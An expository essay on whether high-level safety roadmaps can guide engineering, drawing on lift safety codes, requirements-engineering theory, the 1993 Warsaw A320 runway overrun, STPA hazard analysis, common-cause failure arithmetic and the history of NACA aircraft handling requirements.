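# Whether high-level safety roadmaps can guide the engineering of advanced systems, and how specific they must be

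## What a safety roadmap is, and when it can be said to guide engineering

A safety roadmap sets out safety goals for a technology and the planned steps, often dated, for reaching them. Regulators, standards bodies, space agencies and companies write them, sometimes before anyone knows in detail what the finished system will look like. Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now write them too. Engineers need something more specific than a goal, because they have to know what to build and how to test it. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight faced the question of whether a roadmap can tell them this, and how specific it must be to do so, long before AI developers did.

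The word "roadmap" comes from business planning. According to *Roadmapping Roadmapping*, Motorola popularised the method in the 1980s, and it spread through the electronics industry and into other manufacturing. The article quotes Kerr and Phaal (2022), who define a roadmap as "a structured visual chronology of strategic intent". A roadmap in this sense puts intentions in order of time. The definition does not cover safety, or whether anyone can check the result. For those, one has to look at the rules engineers already work under.

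### From a goal to a test

The passenger lift is a good example because the danger is easy to picture and the rules are public. The most abstract level is a safety goal, which states the desired outcome but leaves open how to achieve it. For a lift, the goal is that the car must not fall. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/33/EU* (2014), the European law on lifts, sets a more guarded version of this goal, requiring designers to choose the ropes and their attachments so as "to minimize the risk of the car falling". A goal can also be set before anyone knows how to achieve it. In a preliminary remark, the legislators concede that the state of the art may put some of their objectives out of reach, in which case the designer must come as close as possible.

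The design criterion is a step further down. It is a rule that names a function or property every design must have but leaves the mechanism open. One criterion for lifts is that the brake must hold without power. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' lift code (ASME, 2004) is more specific. It requires that springs or gravity apply the brake and that the powered mechanism only release it, so a power cut leaves the brake on.

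The brake alone does not secure the goal, because it acts on the driving machine, which holds the car only through the ropes. If the ropes break or slip in their grooves, even a working brake cannot hold the car. The European directive therefore also requires the device that prevents free fall to be independent of the means of suspension. It leaves the choice of device to the designer.

A requirement is a condition that a system or one of its parts must meet, stated so that someone can judge compliance. A design criterion that a third party can check is technically a broad requirement, but the word is most useful for more detailed conditions that include numbers. The usual protection against a falling lift car is an overspeed governor, a wheel that turns with a rope as the car moves. TK Elevator's *governor module* page describes how it works. At a preset speed, a jaw seizes the governor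 rope. Because the car is still descending, the stopped rope moves a lever on the car, which drives a second set of jaws against the guide rails until the car halts.

The ASME code sets the minimum speed at which a lift's governor may trip at 115% of rated speed, a figure people often give as the trip speed itself, and a table sets the maximum. The installer may set the governor anywhere from 1.15 to 1.40 m/s for a car rated at 1 m/s, and from 5.75 to 6.00 m/s for a car rated at 5 m/s. The *Governors* section of the California Code of Regulations, which covers lifts whose installation contracts date from before 25 October 1998, has the same 115% minimum.

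The stop itself can hurt people, and the two sets of rules address this at different levels of detail. The European directive forbids any deceleration "harmful to the occupants", which can't be measured as written. ASME limits the stopping distance, which an inspector can measure with a tape. With gradual safety gear, a fully loaded car whose governor trips at 1.40 m/s must stop in between 100 and 540 mm. The average deceleration over a stopping distance *d* from speed *v* is *v*²/2*d*, so the shortest permitted stop has an average deceleration of 1.40²/(2 × 0.100), or 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of gravity. The minimum distance for a trip at 6.00 m/s, 1,835 mm, gives the same result.

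Next comes the means of compliance, a method that a regulator accepts as showing that a builder has met a rule. In Europe this role falls to harmonised standards, which a European standards committee writes in support of the directive. The European Commission explains that their use is voluntary. A manufacturer who applies one gets a presumption of conformity with the legal requirements it covers, and a manufacturer who prefers another technical solution may use it if it meets the same requirements. In that case the body examining the design has to judge the alternative against the law directly. (Some industries go further and ask the builder for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.)

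The most concrete level is the acceptance test, a measurement or check with a pass mark that decides whether the builder has met a requirement. Under the California rules, every governor must pass a field test before the state issues a permit to operate the lift. A state representative watches the test, or the state accepts a report from a witness it recognises as competent. If the running test does not establish the tripping speed, the tester takes off the governor rope and drives the wheel by hand or by motor until it trips. The adjustment is then sealed, and anyone who later breaks the seal must have the governor checked again.

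The goal that a lift car must not fall eventually becomes a governor speed stamped on a metal plate. Each step from the goal to that speed makes the instruction easier to follow and check, but also narrows what it covers. For example, a governor can pass its test even if the lift's landing doors open onto an empty shaft.

### Three documents that share a name

People use the word "roadmap" for at least three kinds of document, and much confusion follows from treating them as one.

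A list of outcomes specifies what must be true at the end. People can agree on it early, and it usually remains valid when technology changes, because it contains so little about technology. For lifts, a typical entry would be "No passenger dies in a falling car." Lift designers would all agree to this, but it wouldn't change their designs.

A design framework connects the outcomes to functions, and the functions to some way of checking them. The clearest description is in *Goal-based standards*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Its framework has at least one goal, functional requirements for that goal, and a procedure for verifying that detailed rules satisfy both. The detailed rules come mostly from classification societies, which set technical rules for building ships, and auditors then compare those rules with the goals. A shipyard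 may never open the top-level document, so any guidance it gets from the goals comes through the people who write the rules it follows.

A schedule of work sets out who will do what, and by when. Of the three, it is the closest to Kerr and Phaal's definition. Schedules are good at keeping research moving, but a team can deliver every study on time and still not know whether the brake holds, because a milestone such as "Finish the brake study by June" only requires the study to be finished.

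A full safety roadmap has outcomes to aim at, dated steps, and enough of a framework connecting them that an engineer can see why a step serves an outcome. Many documents could be called safety roadmaps with only one of these, so it helps to find out which one a document contains before judging whether it has worked.

### Three tests of guidance

Engineers can read and approve of a document without being guided by it. Three tests help define what it means for a document to guide them.

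A safety roadmap should rule out some designs that engineers would otherwise have built. The European rule that a lift's fall-prevention device be independent of the suspension excludes any design in which the device depends on the ropes whose failure it is meant to guard against, and such a design might well be cheaper. A requirement that lifts be "safe" excludes nothing, since no manufacturer believes its lifts are unsafe.

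A roadmap should also specify what an identifiable person or role must do next. The European directive requires the manufacturer and the installer to assess the risks of their product and then take that assessment into account in the design. This is still fairly general, but it gives two named parties a first task. A prohibition can meet the exclusion criterion well and this one poorly, because it removes an option without indicating what the engineer should build instead.

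An outsider should also be able to tell whether the builder followed the roadmap. IMO includes this among its basic principles, asking for standards specific enough that readers will not interpret them differently. This is hard to achieve even in numbered clauses. In *Understanding the Requirements of the New EN-81 Standards*, Tanno examines parts of the European lift standard and repeatedly finds passages whose meaning he has to guess. One of his examples concerns lifts that rely on several machine brakes to stop a car from moving off with its doors open. The rule requires redundancy, so the lift must be able to stop with at least one brake out of action. Tanno writes that in many installations the people responsible do not know whether an ordinary stop already needs all the brakes. If it does, the lift has no redundancy and does not comply. This is one practitioner's reading, and a standards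 committee might answer some of his doubts. The brake rule is clear enough, though, and what is missing is a measurement of how many brakes an ordinary stop needs.

A schedule of work may do well on the last two tests without ruling out any design. Even if a list of outcomes does badly on all three, it can still be useful, for instance in settling what the public has a right to expect.

A standard may only record what engineers already did, and none of the tests removes this difficulty. Suppose every lift maker was already setting governors at around 120% of rated speed when a committee first wrote the practice down. Every lift would comply and inspectors would confirm it, but the document would have changed nothing. A machine's compliance with a rule is therefore weak evidence that the rule guided its design. Better evidence would be a drawing that changed after the rule appeared, a manufacturer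 who objected to the cost, or a failed test that forced a redesign. The "otherwise" condition in the test of exclusion requires this kind of evidence, and it is usually the hardest part to establish.

Recording existing practice can still be useful. A code that makes the best firms' practice compulsory changes what their cheaper competitors must do, even if it changes nothing for the best firms. A rule based on past experience can also shape later designs. ASME's *Safety Standards Enable Elevators to Reach New Heights* recounts how unsupervised passengers tended to crowd into automated lifts, and how the 1955 edition of the American code then required passenger lifts to cope with a 25% overload. The rule came from experience with existing lifts, but a designer starting work the following year had to make the next lift stronger because of it.

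### Early goals, or learning by building

One position in arguments about safety roadmaps is that goals set early shape the design while changes are still cheap. Lifts illustrate this. Safety gear stops a lift car by clamping the guide rails, so the force passes into the rails, their brackets and the building behind them. The ASME code therefore requires the supporting structure to withstand the stop of a fully loaded car. An architect who knows this before the walls go up can provide for it at little cost, instead of having to reinforce a finished shaft later.

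Supporters of early goals also argue that prescriptive rules, which name the measure to take, can become outdated as designs change. IMO reports that its Maritime Safety Committee turned to goals because it recognised in the 1990s that prescriptive rules could not cope with new ship designs. A goal that applies to any design avoids this problem. IMO is describing its own reform, so its account is good evidence of the motive but little evidence that the goals produced better ships.

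The opposing view is that useful detail comes only from building things and watching them fail. Elevator World's *History of the Safety Gear* describes an early device that stopped a falling lift by driving a knife into the timber guide rails. It met its goal, but each stop damaged the rails so badly that they needed replacing, often with the lift out of service for a long time. The device also went off when no one was in danger, because the blade ran too close to the wood or because dirt had built up. It is hard to see how anyone could have derived the need to tolerate dirt from the goal of preventing falls; people discovered it by running lifts.

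People who hold this view may still see some use in goals, but they claim that a goal without experience behind it gives engineers little they did not already have, and that detail written too early will probably be wrong. New evidence can challenge even mature rules. For example, the European standard contains a note that repeated stops on the same stretch of machined rail could considerably reduce friction. Tanno counters with a 2007 trade-fair demonstration in which one make of safety gear went through 121 drop tests without losing performance. A demonstration of one product does not refute a general caution, but it is a reason to review the clause.

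Much of the disagreement is about how many of a system's possible failures engineers can foresee from the goal before anything runs. With lifts, they could foresee a broken rope but not the problem of dirt. If early goals guide design as their supporters claim, there should be cases in which engineers changed a design on paper because of a written goal, without an accident to prompt them. If learning by building is what matters, detailed clauses should mostly follow failures, and those written beforehand should look vague or mistaken in hindsight. The second view is harder to defend for technologies whose first serious failure would be intolerable, because its defenders have to explain where the experience would come from. Small-scale trials and component tests are the obvious answer, but how well they represent the full system varies widely between technologies.

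## How a safety goal is broken down into requirements for parts

Before designing any part of a lift, engineers have to work out what the ropes, governor, rails and controller must each do to keep the car from falling. In this process, called refinement, they replace a goal with more specific requirements that together should secure it. Each refinement assumes that a system that meets the new requirements will also meet the original goal, but this can be false even when every part passes its test.

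### What the parts must add up to

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift controller to show how a single refinement works. The customer wants the car to rise to a floor and stop there. The controller can only switch the motor and read a sensor at each floor, so facts about the equipment are needed to connect what it does to where the car stops. The sensor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor goes off. If the controller switches off the motor as soon as the sensor comes on, the car will stop a quarter of an inch below the floor.

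Suppose wear in the brake lets the car coast 9 inches. The car now stops three-quarters of an inch too high, and passengers may trip. The software has done what its author intended, so testing it alone would not reveal the problem.

Jackson worked out the general form of this argument with the computer scientist Pamela Zave. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, write it as:

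*D*, *S* ⊢ *R*

*R* is the condition people want in the world, such as an elevator car level with the floor. *S* is the specification of the machine, which refers only to things the machine can sense or control. *D* is domain knowledge, meaning what the engineers know or assume about the machine's surroundings. The sign ⊢ means that *R* follows from *D* and *S* by deduction, so any other fact the argument needs must be added to *D*, where someone can check it. Zave writes that for requirements the environment "is not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

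According to Jackson, refinement is finished when the specification contains only two kinds of instruction: to cause an event within a set time whenever some condition holds, or not to permit the event whenever it holds. The machine must be able to determine the condition from what it has sensed so far. A programmer can then write the software without knowing anything about lifts. This division of labour is useful, but it makes the programmer unlikely to notice a wrong coasting distance.

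If the deduction fails, Godfrey and colleagues suggest strengthening the specification, strengthening the domain knowledge, or weakening the requirement. Strengthening the domain knowledge is the easiest on paper, since an engineer can close almost any gap by assuming something convenient. In one of their examples, a traffic light that never shows green in both directions prevents collisions only if drivers obey it. They suggest that steel walls that pop up on red would remove the need for that assumption.

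### Trees of goals

A real system needs many layers of these deductions. In *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, the computer scientist van Lamsweerde describes how engineers arrange them in a tree with the broadest goals at the top. In an AND-refinement, satisfying all the sub-goals is enough to satisfy the parent goal. In an OR-refinement, the parent has several alternative sets of sub-goals, and satisfying any one set is enough.

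The goal of stopping a lift car whose ropes have broken can be AND-refined into three sub-goals: the governor trips within its permitted speed range, the governor's rope drives the jaws against the rails, and the rails and building withstand the force. If any of these fails, the car may not stop. A designer who has another device for catching the car would add an OR branch with its own sub-goals.

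The branching ends when a single agent, which may be a person, a device or a piece of software, can take responsibility for each goal. Van Lamsweerde calls one of these lowest-level goals a requirement if the new software is responsible for it, and an assumption if something in the software's environment is. The software cannot enforce assumptions, which he writes "will hopefully be satisfied" through physical laws, regulations and organisational norms.

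Engineers can use the tree to check a specification for missing and irrelevant requirements. The specification is complete if they can prove every goal from it and the known properties of the domain, and a requirement is irrelevant if no proof uses it. But completeness depends on which goals are listed, so a lift specification can be complete and still leave out the landing doors if nobody listed a goal for them.

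### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft had no technical fault, and its braking logic did what its designers had specified.

An A320 slows down after landing with ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, and thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards. Because spoilers or reversers deploying fully in flight could bring an aircraft down, the designers wanted them to work only on the ground. A computer cannot directly sense that an aircraft is on the ground, so the designers had to choose signs of it. The reversers would deploy only when weight had compressed the shock absorbers of both main landing gears.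 The spoilers would deploy only under the same condition or when wheel speed was above 72 knots on both main gears. The wheel brakes had a separate condition based on wheel speed.

The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and approached fast. They landed with one wing low to counter a crosswind. The right main wheels touched down 770 m along the runway, but the left ones followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 m. Until then the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, and the crew could not override the lock. By then 1,275 m of runway remained, and the wheel brakes took about four more seconds to start working.

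| Term | For the spoilers and reversers | At Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| *R* | The crew can use them when, and only when, the aircraft is on the runway | Failed for nine seconds |
| *S* | Unlock them when the chosen signs of being on the ground are present | Held |
| *D* | An aircraft on the runway always shows those signs promptly | False |

In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) calculated why the signs were missing. He had been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, so he knew the design well but was not an outsider to it. He estimates that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Each of the two main shock absorbers needed a load of about 6.3 tonnes before it would move, or 12.6 tonnes for the pair. Even with the wings level, the spoilers and reversers would have been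 about four seconds late.

The other sign of landing, wheel speed, was also missing. Lightly loaded, worn tyres tend to aquaplane on a flooded runway, riding on a film of water instead of gripping the surface, so they don't spin up to speed. Leyman describes the wheel-speed condition as needing only one main gear on the ground, in which case aquaplaning prevented it from being met. If both sets of wheels had to turn, the condition would have failed on a dry runway too, because the left wheels were still in the air.

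Textbook versions of the accident are simpler. Godfrey and colleagues, and van Lamsweerde in *From Worlds to Machines*, give the false assumption as "the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway". The sign that mattered for the reversers was actually weight, not wheel rotation. Either way, the error was in *D*, and further testing of the software against *S* would not have found it.

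The false assumption in the braking logic was one of several causes of the overrun. Leyman calculates that if one main gear and the nose gear had been enough to unlock the system, the aircraft would have stopped within 2,510 to 2,745 m, depending on what else he changes. The runway had 2,830 m available. Without aquaplaning, the aircraft would have needed about 2,350 m, and at the limits of speed and tailwind in Lufthansa's manual, about 2,225 m. Any of these changes would have prevented the overrun, and he declines to single one out. Some of his aerodynamic inputs are informed guesses, but his model places the point where the aircraft slowed to 70 knots within a few metres of the actual point.

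The truth of *D* also depended partly on a speed limit in Lufthansa's manual, which the designers of the braking logic did not control. Leyman estimated that the logic worked at up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. Airbus's manual let pilots add 15 knots in windshear, which left a margin of 8. Lufthansa's let them add 20, which left a margin of 3 in winds that might reach 30 knots. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway even faster than Lufthansa's limit.

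Engineers could have made any of the three repairs. They could have changed *S* by letting one main gear and the nose gear trigger unlocking, as Leyman says the larger A330 and A340 do. He also understood from informal contacts that Airbus later added logic to remove some lift immediately on touchdown, which puts weight on the wheels sooner and brings *D* closer to being true. Forbidding landings in such conditions would weaken *R*. Each repair has drawbacks. For example, an easier unlocking condition is also easier to satisfy by mistake in the air.

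The Warsaw case gives some support to setting goals early. Engineers could have calculated the missing weight before the first flight from the aircraft's mass, the lift from its wings at a given speed and the stiffness of its shock absorbers, unlike the trouble that dirt caused in early lift safety gear. Had someone written down the assumption that "an aircraft on the runway compresses both shock absorbers", a colleague could have checked it with a few lines of arithmetic. Without hindsight, though, it is hard to know which of several hundred assumptions to check.

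Ladkin, in *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, translated the crew manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation and found that this helped identify ambiguities and omissions. But a notation cannot establish whether a wheel spins on a flooded runway. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving something about a model, which is mathematics, from proving that the model is correct, which takes observation.

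### Deriving constraints from unsafe commands

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, proposes a different way to turn goals into requirements, called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It derives requirements from the ways a controller's commands can be unsafe, where the controller may be a computer or a person. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to use the method on real projects.

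The slides of *UMich Aero Lecture* list the assumptions an engineer must make to split a system into parts: each part operates independently, each part acts the same alone as it does in the whole, and interactions can be studied in pairs. The lecture argues that these assumptions no longer hold for tightly coupled systems with a lot of software. On this view, safety comes from how the parts interact and is not a property of any single part.

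Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, sets out four steps. Analysts define the losses and hazards they want to avoid, draw a diagram of which controller commands what, look for unsafe commands, and then look for the scenarios that would produce them. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which are easy to see with the A320's reversers:

- The controller withholds the command when the system needs it, as when the aircraft is on the runway.
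- It gives the command when it shouldn't, as in flight.
- It gives the command too early, too late or out of order.
- It stops the command too soon or applies it for too long.

Each unsafe command becomes a constraint on the controller, worded much like a specification. For example, the controller must unlock the spoilers within a stated number of seconds of touchdown. A delay of nine seconds would break any reasonable version of that constraint. The analysts then ask how the controller might be late. They look at its process model, which is STPA's term for the controller's internal picture of the thing it controls. According to *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements*, accidents often occur when this model is wrong. At Warsaw, the model wrongly showed the aircraft as in flight.

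The same kind of mistake has had other causes. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft whose legs vibrated as they unfolded. The computer registered the vibration as touchdown and disabled the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) covers the crash of a Learjet 60 in South Carolina in 2008. A tyre exploded during take-off, and the debris damaged sensors on the landing gear. When the crew tried to abandon the take-off, the computer registered the aircraft as flying, did not carry out the pilots' commands for reverse thrust and increased forward thrust instead. Thomas notes that the control system operated exactly as designed, but warns that many factors contributed to the accident.

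STPA has an advantage over a careless goal tree here. An engineer who starts from "the reversers must never deploy in flight" can easily forget the opposite danger, whereas STPA's four questions cover both. But the engineer still has to think of a flooded runway when listing the scenarios. These examples also come from people who teach the method, looking back at known accidents. They are good evidence that STPA can describe such failures, but weaker evidence that engineers using it would have found them in time.

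### Dividing a risk budget

A safety goal can also be a number. Suppose a system may fail catastrophically no more than once in a billion uses, a limit like those civil aviation sets for its worst failures. If ten functions could each cause the catastrophe alone, their failure probabilities add up, so each may fail no more than once in 10 billion uses. A single component is unlikely to be that reliable, so engineers usually give the function two channels, either of which can do the job. The function is then lost only if both fail.

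If each channel fails with probability *p* = 1 in 100,000, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability *p*², or 1 in 10 billion. The budget is met exactly. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, a shared power supply or the same software error. Engineers call this common-cause failure. With β for the shared fraction, the probability of losing both channels is

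β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

For β = 0.1, the shared term is 1 in a million and the independent term is less than 1 in 10 billion, so the total is about 1 in a million. This one function now fails 1,000 times as often as the budget allows for the whole system.

Better components don't remove the problem:

| Failure probability of each channel | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
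|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 billion | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 trillion | about 1 in 100 million |

Assuming independence makes the answer wrong by a factor of 100 with poor components and by a factor of a million with excellent ones. A third channel would not help if the shared cause disables all three.

The shared term exceeds *p*² as soon as β is greater than *p*. For channels that fail once in 100,000 uses, the independent calculation is therefore roughly accurate only if far fewer than one failure in 100,000 has a shared cause. Nobody could confirm this by counting, because it would take hundreds of thousands of failures of a component that rarely fails. Tests can support the failure probability for each channel, but the case for independence has to rest on a design that gives the channels separate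 power, separate locations and preferably different physical principles. This is why the European lift rule that the safety device must not depend on the ropes improves safety more than a slightly more reliable governor would.

Weight on the wheels and wheel rotation, which look like separate evidence of landing, had a shared cause of this kind at Warsaw. A wheel carrying little weight is also more likely to aquaplane, and so may not spin up. No sensor broke, so sensor failure statistics would not have revealed the connection.

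### What a correct derivation can leave out

Godfrey and colleagues give an example in which the logic is sound but the result may still be dangerous. At a level crossing, the gate must be down whenever a train is there. The gate takes 10 seconds to close and starts when a train is 200 m away, so it will be down in time as long as trains travel at less than 20 m/s. That completes the proof, but they then ask whether cars and people already on the crossing have time to get clear, and whether the closing gate will trap them. The proof does not cover these questions because the tree has no branch for them.

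Interactions between parts are harder to spot, since one of the parts may seem unrelated to the problem. Van Lamsweerde's example in *From Worlds to Machines* is a car whose handbrake releases automatically when the driver wants to set off. The controller can't detect what the driver wants, so the designers make it release the brake when the engine speed rises, reasoning that a driver who wants to set off presses the accelerator, which raises the engine speed. On a hot day the air conditioning also raises the engine speed, so the brake releases even though nobody has pressed the accelerator.

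He recommends obstacle analysis to find such cases. The engineer takes an assumption, supposes it is false, and works backwards to events that would make it so. Experts on the equipment then judge how likely and how serious each event is. For the handbrake, the engineer would ask what else could raise the engine speed. The designers can then exclude the air conditioning explicitly or give the driver a button. The method makes the search more orderly, but it still depends on what people know about cars.

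Van Lamsweerde calls a goal "soft" when nobody can clearly establish whether a system has satisfied it. Engineers usually settle for sub-goals that contribute to such a goal to an acceptable degree. "The system behaves as intended" is a soft goal, and it is especially difficult to refine for AI systems with a wide range of uses. Parts of it can be made precise. "Never transfer money without a signed approval" fits Jackson's form, because software can detect both the transfer and the signature. "Do what the user meant" does not, because what the user meant is a fact about the user's mind, and the system receives only the user's words. Developers could write hundreds of precise rules, each worth having, but to call them an AND-refinement they would also have to claim that the rules together are sufficient, and nobody knows how to support that claim here.

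Systems that learn from data add a difficulty with *S*. In conventional software, someone writes a specification and a programmer implements it. In a learned system, much of the behaviour comes from training examples, and there may be no exact description of it to use in a proof. Godfrey and colleagues conclude, in a brief remark at the end of a lecture, that *S* is then informal too, like *D* and *R*. Developers therefore have to replace the deduction with a measured success rate, and van Lamsweerde observes that arguments about requirements become much more complicated when a condition need only hold in some percentage of cases. The measured rate also applies in real use only if the cases there resemble the test cases, which is another assumption in *D*. A formal guarantee for AI would first need a precise *R* to prove.

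Developers of learned systems have no settled method for writing *D* that they could borrow. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (Araújo, Araújo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on requirements in general, reports that the literature still lacks a systematic account of how to use domain knowledge effectively. Developers can sometimes narrow the goal and give it to a conventional device outside the learned part. For example, a lift governor stops a car that descends too fast, whatever the controller commands. A similar limit on an AI system's actions could be specified and tested in the ordinary way, but it would secure only the narrow goal its designers had written down.

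## Finding out what to measure: aircraft handling, 1918 to 1943

"The aircraft should handle well" is what van Lamsweerde calls a soft goal, one with no clear test of success. In 1918 American researchers could offer designers little more than that. By 1941 they had 17 groups of requirements, many with numerical limits that a test pilot could check in flight. Vincenti (1990) devotes a chapter of *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* to this work, which he dates from 1918 to 1943.

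### Stable, but not too stable

Theorists first approached good handling through stability. An inherently stable aircraft returns to steady flight after a gust even if the pilot lets go of the controls. The aeronautical engineer Vincenti traces the idea in *How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable* (Invention & Technology, 1988). In 1911 the British mathematician G. H. Bryan published the first rigorous analysis of how an aircraft responds to a disturbance, and researchers in Britain and at MIT then measured the stability of models in wind tunnels. They could establish how stable a design was but not how stable it should be. The usual advice was that an aircraft should be "stable, but not too stable", which the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the US government's aeronautical research body, repeated in its annual report for 1918.

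That advice did not rule out any design, and pilots did not seem to need it. The Sopwith Camel fighter and the Curtiss Jenny trainer were both unstable, and thousands of pilots learned to fly in the Jenny. In 1921, after two years of flight tests, the NACA engineer Frederick Norton and the test pilot Eddie Allen wrote that pilots generally could not tell a stable aircraft from an unstable one. They also wrote that a pilot was just as satisfied with the unstable one if the forces on the controls were small, and this observation proved the more useful of the two.

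Designers had some numerical rules. General Aviation News (2020) quotes the US Army's 1922 design handbook, which placed the centre of gravity of a conventional aircraft between 25 and 33% of the way back along the wing's mean chord (its average width from front to back). This rule shaped handling because the centre of gravity has a large effect on stability, but a designer who followed it still could not know what pilots would think of the aircraft.

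Between 1920 and 1935 the doubts about stability disappeared. Vincenti attributes this to changes in the pilot's job. Flights were longer and more tiring, pilots flew in cloud by instruments, and they had to take their hands off the controls to work the radio. He admits that the shift is hard to trace in the records, so his explanation is a plausible reconstruction. If he is right, good handling was hard to define partly because the tasks aircraft had to perform were still changing.

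### A draft with unreliable numbers

In the 1930s the aeronautical engineer Edward Warner advised the Douglas company on the DC-4, a large four-engined airliner. Phillips, an engineer who joined NACA in 1940, credits him in the memoir *Journey in Aeronautical Research* with the first American attempt to write requirements for flying qualities. Warner asked airline pilots, engineers and researchers what mattered to them and how to test it. He then took the results to NACA, whose staff rewrote them in terms of quantities that instruments could measure.

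*Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (Soulé, 1940) describes the first trial of the draft, on a five-seat Stinson monoplane in the autumn of 1937. Soulé warns that most of the numbers in the draft were "quantitatively unreliable", because nobody had the data to set them properly. NACA had written them down to find out whether they were any good.

Much of the work went into instruments. The engineers fitted the control wheel with four small hydraulic cylinders to record how hard the pilot pushed, pulled or turned it. For the rudder pedal they borrowed a gauge that Bendix had made for car brakes. They also tried filming ordinary cockpit instruments, but the stopwatch hand was too thin to show up on the film. Even accurate readings could mislead because the control cables stretched under load, so the wheel's position did not match that of the elevator, the hinged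 surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down. At some settings the aircraft felt unstable to the pilot although the elevator angles had hardly changed, so measuring only the elevator would have missed the pilot's complaint.

Several of the draft's numbers failed at once. One concerned a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly trades height for speed and back. The draft required each cycle to last at least 40 seconds. Earlier tests had shown that with the engine throttled back, the period in seconds is about 0.262 times the speed in miles per hour, or 26 seconds at 100 mph, and that the designer has little control over it. By that formula, a conventional aircraft would meet the requirement only above about 153 mph. Soulé called a constant period illogical. The requirement was precise, but pilots hardly noticed the oscillation. Soulé noted that they could be satisfied with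 an aircraft in which it grew instead of dying away.

### Sixteen aircraft

Robert Gilruth then led NACA's extension of the tests to other aircraft. His engineers installed recording instruments, had experienced pilots fly a set programme of manoeuvres, and compared the records with the pilots' opinions. By March 1941 they had fully tested 16 aircraft, from light aircraft to a Boeing bomber with a 150-foot wingspan. Gilruth's *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes*, which NACA published in 1943, gives the reasons for each requirement and usually the design features that affect it.

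Control in roll shows what the comparison made possible. The 1937 draft required any aircraft flying at 120 mph or more to bank 15° within two seconds. Gilruth found that pilots of some 20 aircraft of different sizes had been judging something else, the angle of the spiral that the wing tip traces through the air as the aircraft rolls:

*pb*/2*V* ≥ 0.07

Here *p* is the fastest rate of roll in radians per second, *b* the wingspan and *V* the airspeed. Pilots always found aircraft with a value below 0.07 unsatisfactory. At 200 mph, an aircraft with a 40-foot span has to roll at about 59° a second to reach 0.07, but one with a 150-foot span needs only about 16° a second. The same minimum could therefore apply to both a fighter and a heavy bomber.

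| Quality | Draft tried in 1937 | Stinson's result | Gilruth's requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow pitching oscillation | Period of at least 40 s, with a set rate of damping | Period too short up to 140 mph; sometimes unstable | None |
| Sideways oscillation | Period of at least 20 s; amplitude halved in two cycles | Period always too short; damping mostly sufficient | Amplitude halved in two cycles, any period |
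| Roll | 15° of bank in 2 s at 120 mph or more | Met | *pb*/2*V* of at least 0.07 |
| Pull needed in manoeuvres | 60 to 200 lb to reach 0.8 of the design load | Always below 60 lb | Limits on stick force per g |

The engineers sometimes set aside their own expectations when the data contradicted them. Gilruth allowed an aircraft to slip sideways by up to 20° when the pilot applied full aileron (the control for roll) at low speed with the rudder locked. He thought the figure surprisingly high, but he accepted it because so many satisfactory aircraft came close to it.

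He also left out any requirement for spiral stability, the tendency to level out of a gentle bank instead of tightening into a diving turn. Its absence had not hindered the pilots in the tests, and designing for it conflicted with qualities they did need. This decision is more open to question, because the opinions of skilled test pilots were poor evidence about what would happen to less trained pilots in cloud. Phillips explains that pilots correct the spiral without noticing as long as they can see the horizon or read their instruments. In cloud, those without enough instrument training often could not correct it, and so many died that the manoeuvre became known as the graveyard spiral. A requirement might have achieved nothing, though, because no one had a practical design that prevented the spiral.

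### Stick force per g

The requirement for manoeuvres became the best known of these criteria. In level flight the wings support the aircraft's weight, a load of 1 g. In a steady turn with 60° of bank they must support twice that, or 2 g, and the pilot pulls back on the stick to hold the turn. Stick force per g is the extra pull divided by the extra load. If the pilot needs no force on the stick in level flight and a 6 lb pull in the turn, the stick force is 6 lb per g.

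The 1937 draft set limits on the total pull, and when the Stinson's forces all fell below them, Soulé suggested that the limits should vary with speed. Dividing the pull by the load makes this largely unnecessary. At twice the speed, the air resists each degree of elevator movement about four times as strongly, but the pilot needs only about a quarter as much movement for each extra g. These effects roughly cancel, so at a given height the pull per g stays about the same over much of the aircraft's speed range.

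It also corresponds to something the pilot can feel. The pilot feels the force in the hand and the load in the body, and when the two are in proportion, the pilot can judge how tight a turn will be without looking at an instrument. Aircraft that were unstable in turns tended to "dig in", as Gilruth put it, and overshoot the load the pilot wanted. However, the curved path of a turn has a stabilising effect, so an aircraft that is slightly unstable in straight flight may still need a steady pull in a turn. This may partly explain why pilots had been content with aircraft that the theorists called unstable.

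Gilruth set three limits:

- For transports and heavy bombers, the force should be less than 50 lb per g.
- For fighters it should be less than 6 lb per g, because their pilots found anything more heavy.
- In any aircraft, reaching the greatest load the structure is allowed to take should require a steady pull of at least 30 lb.

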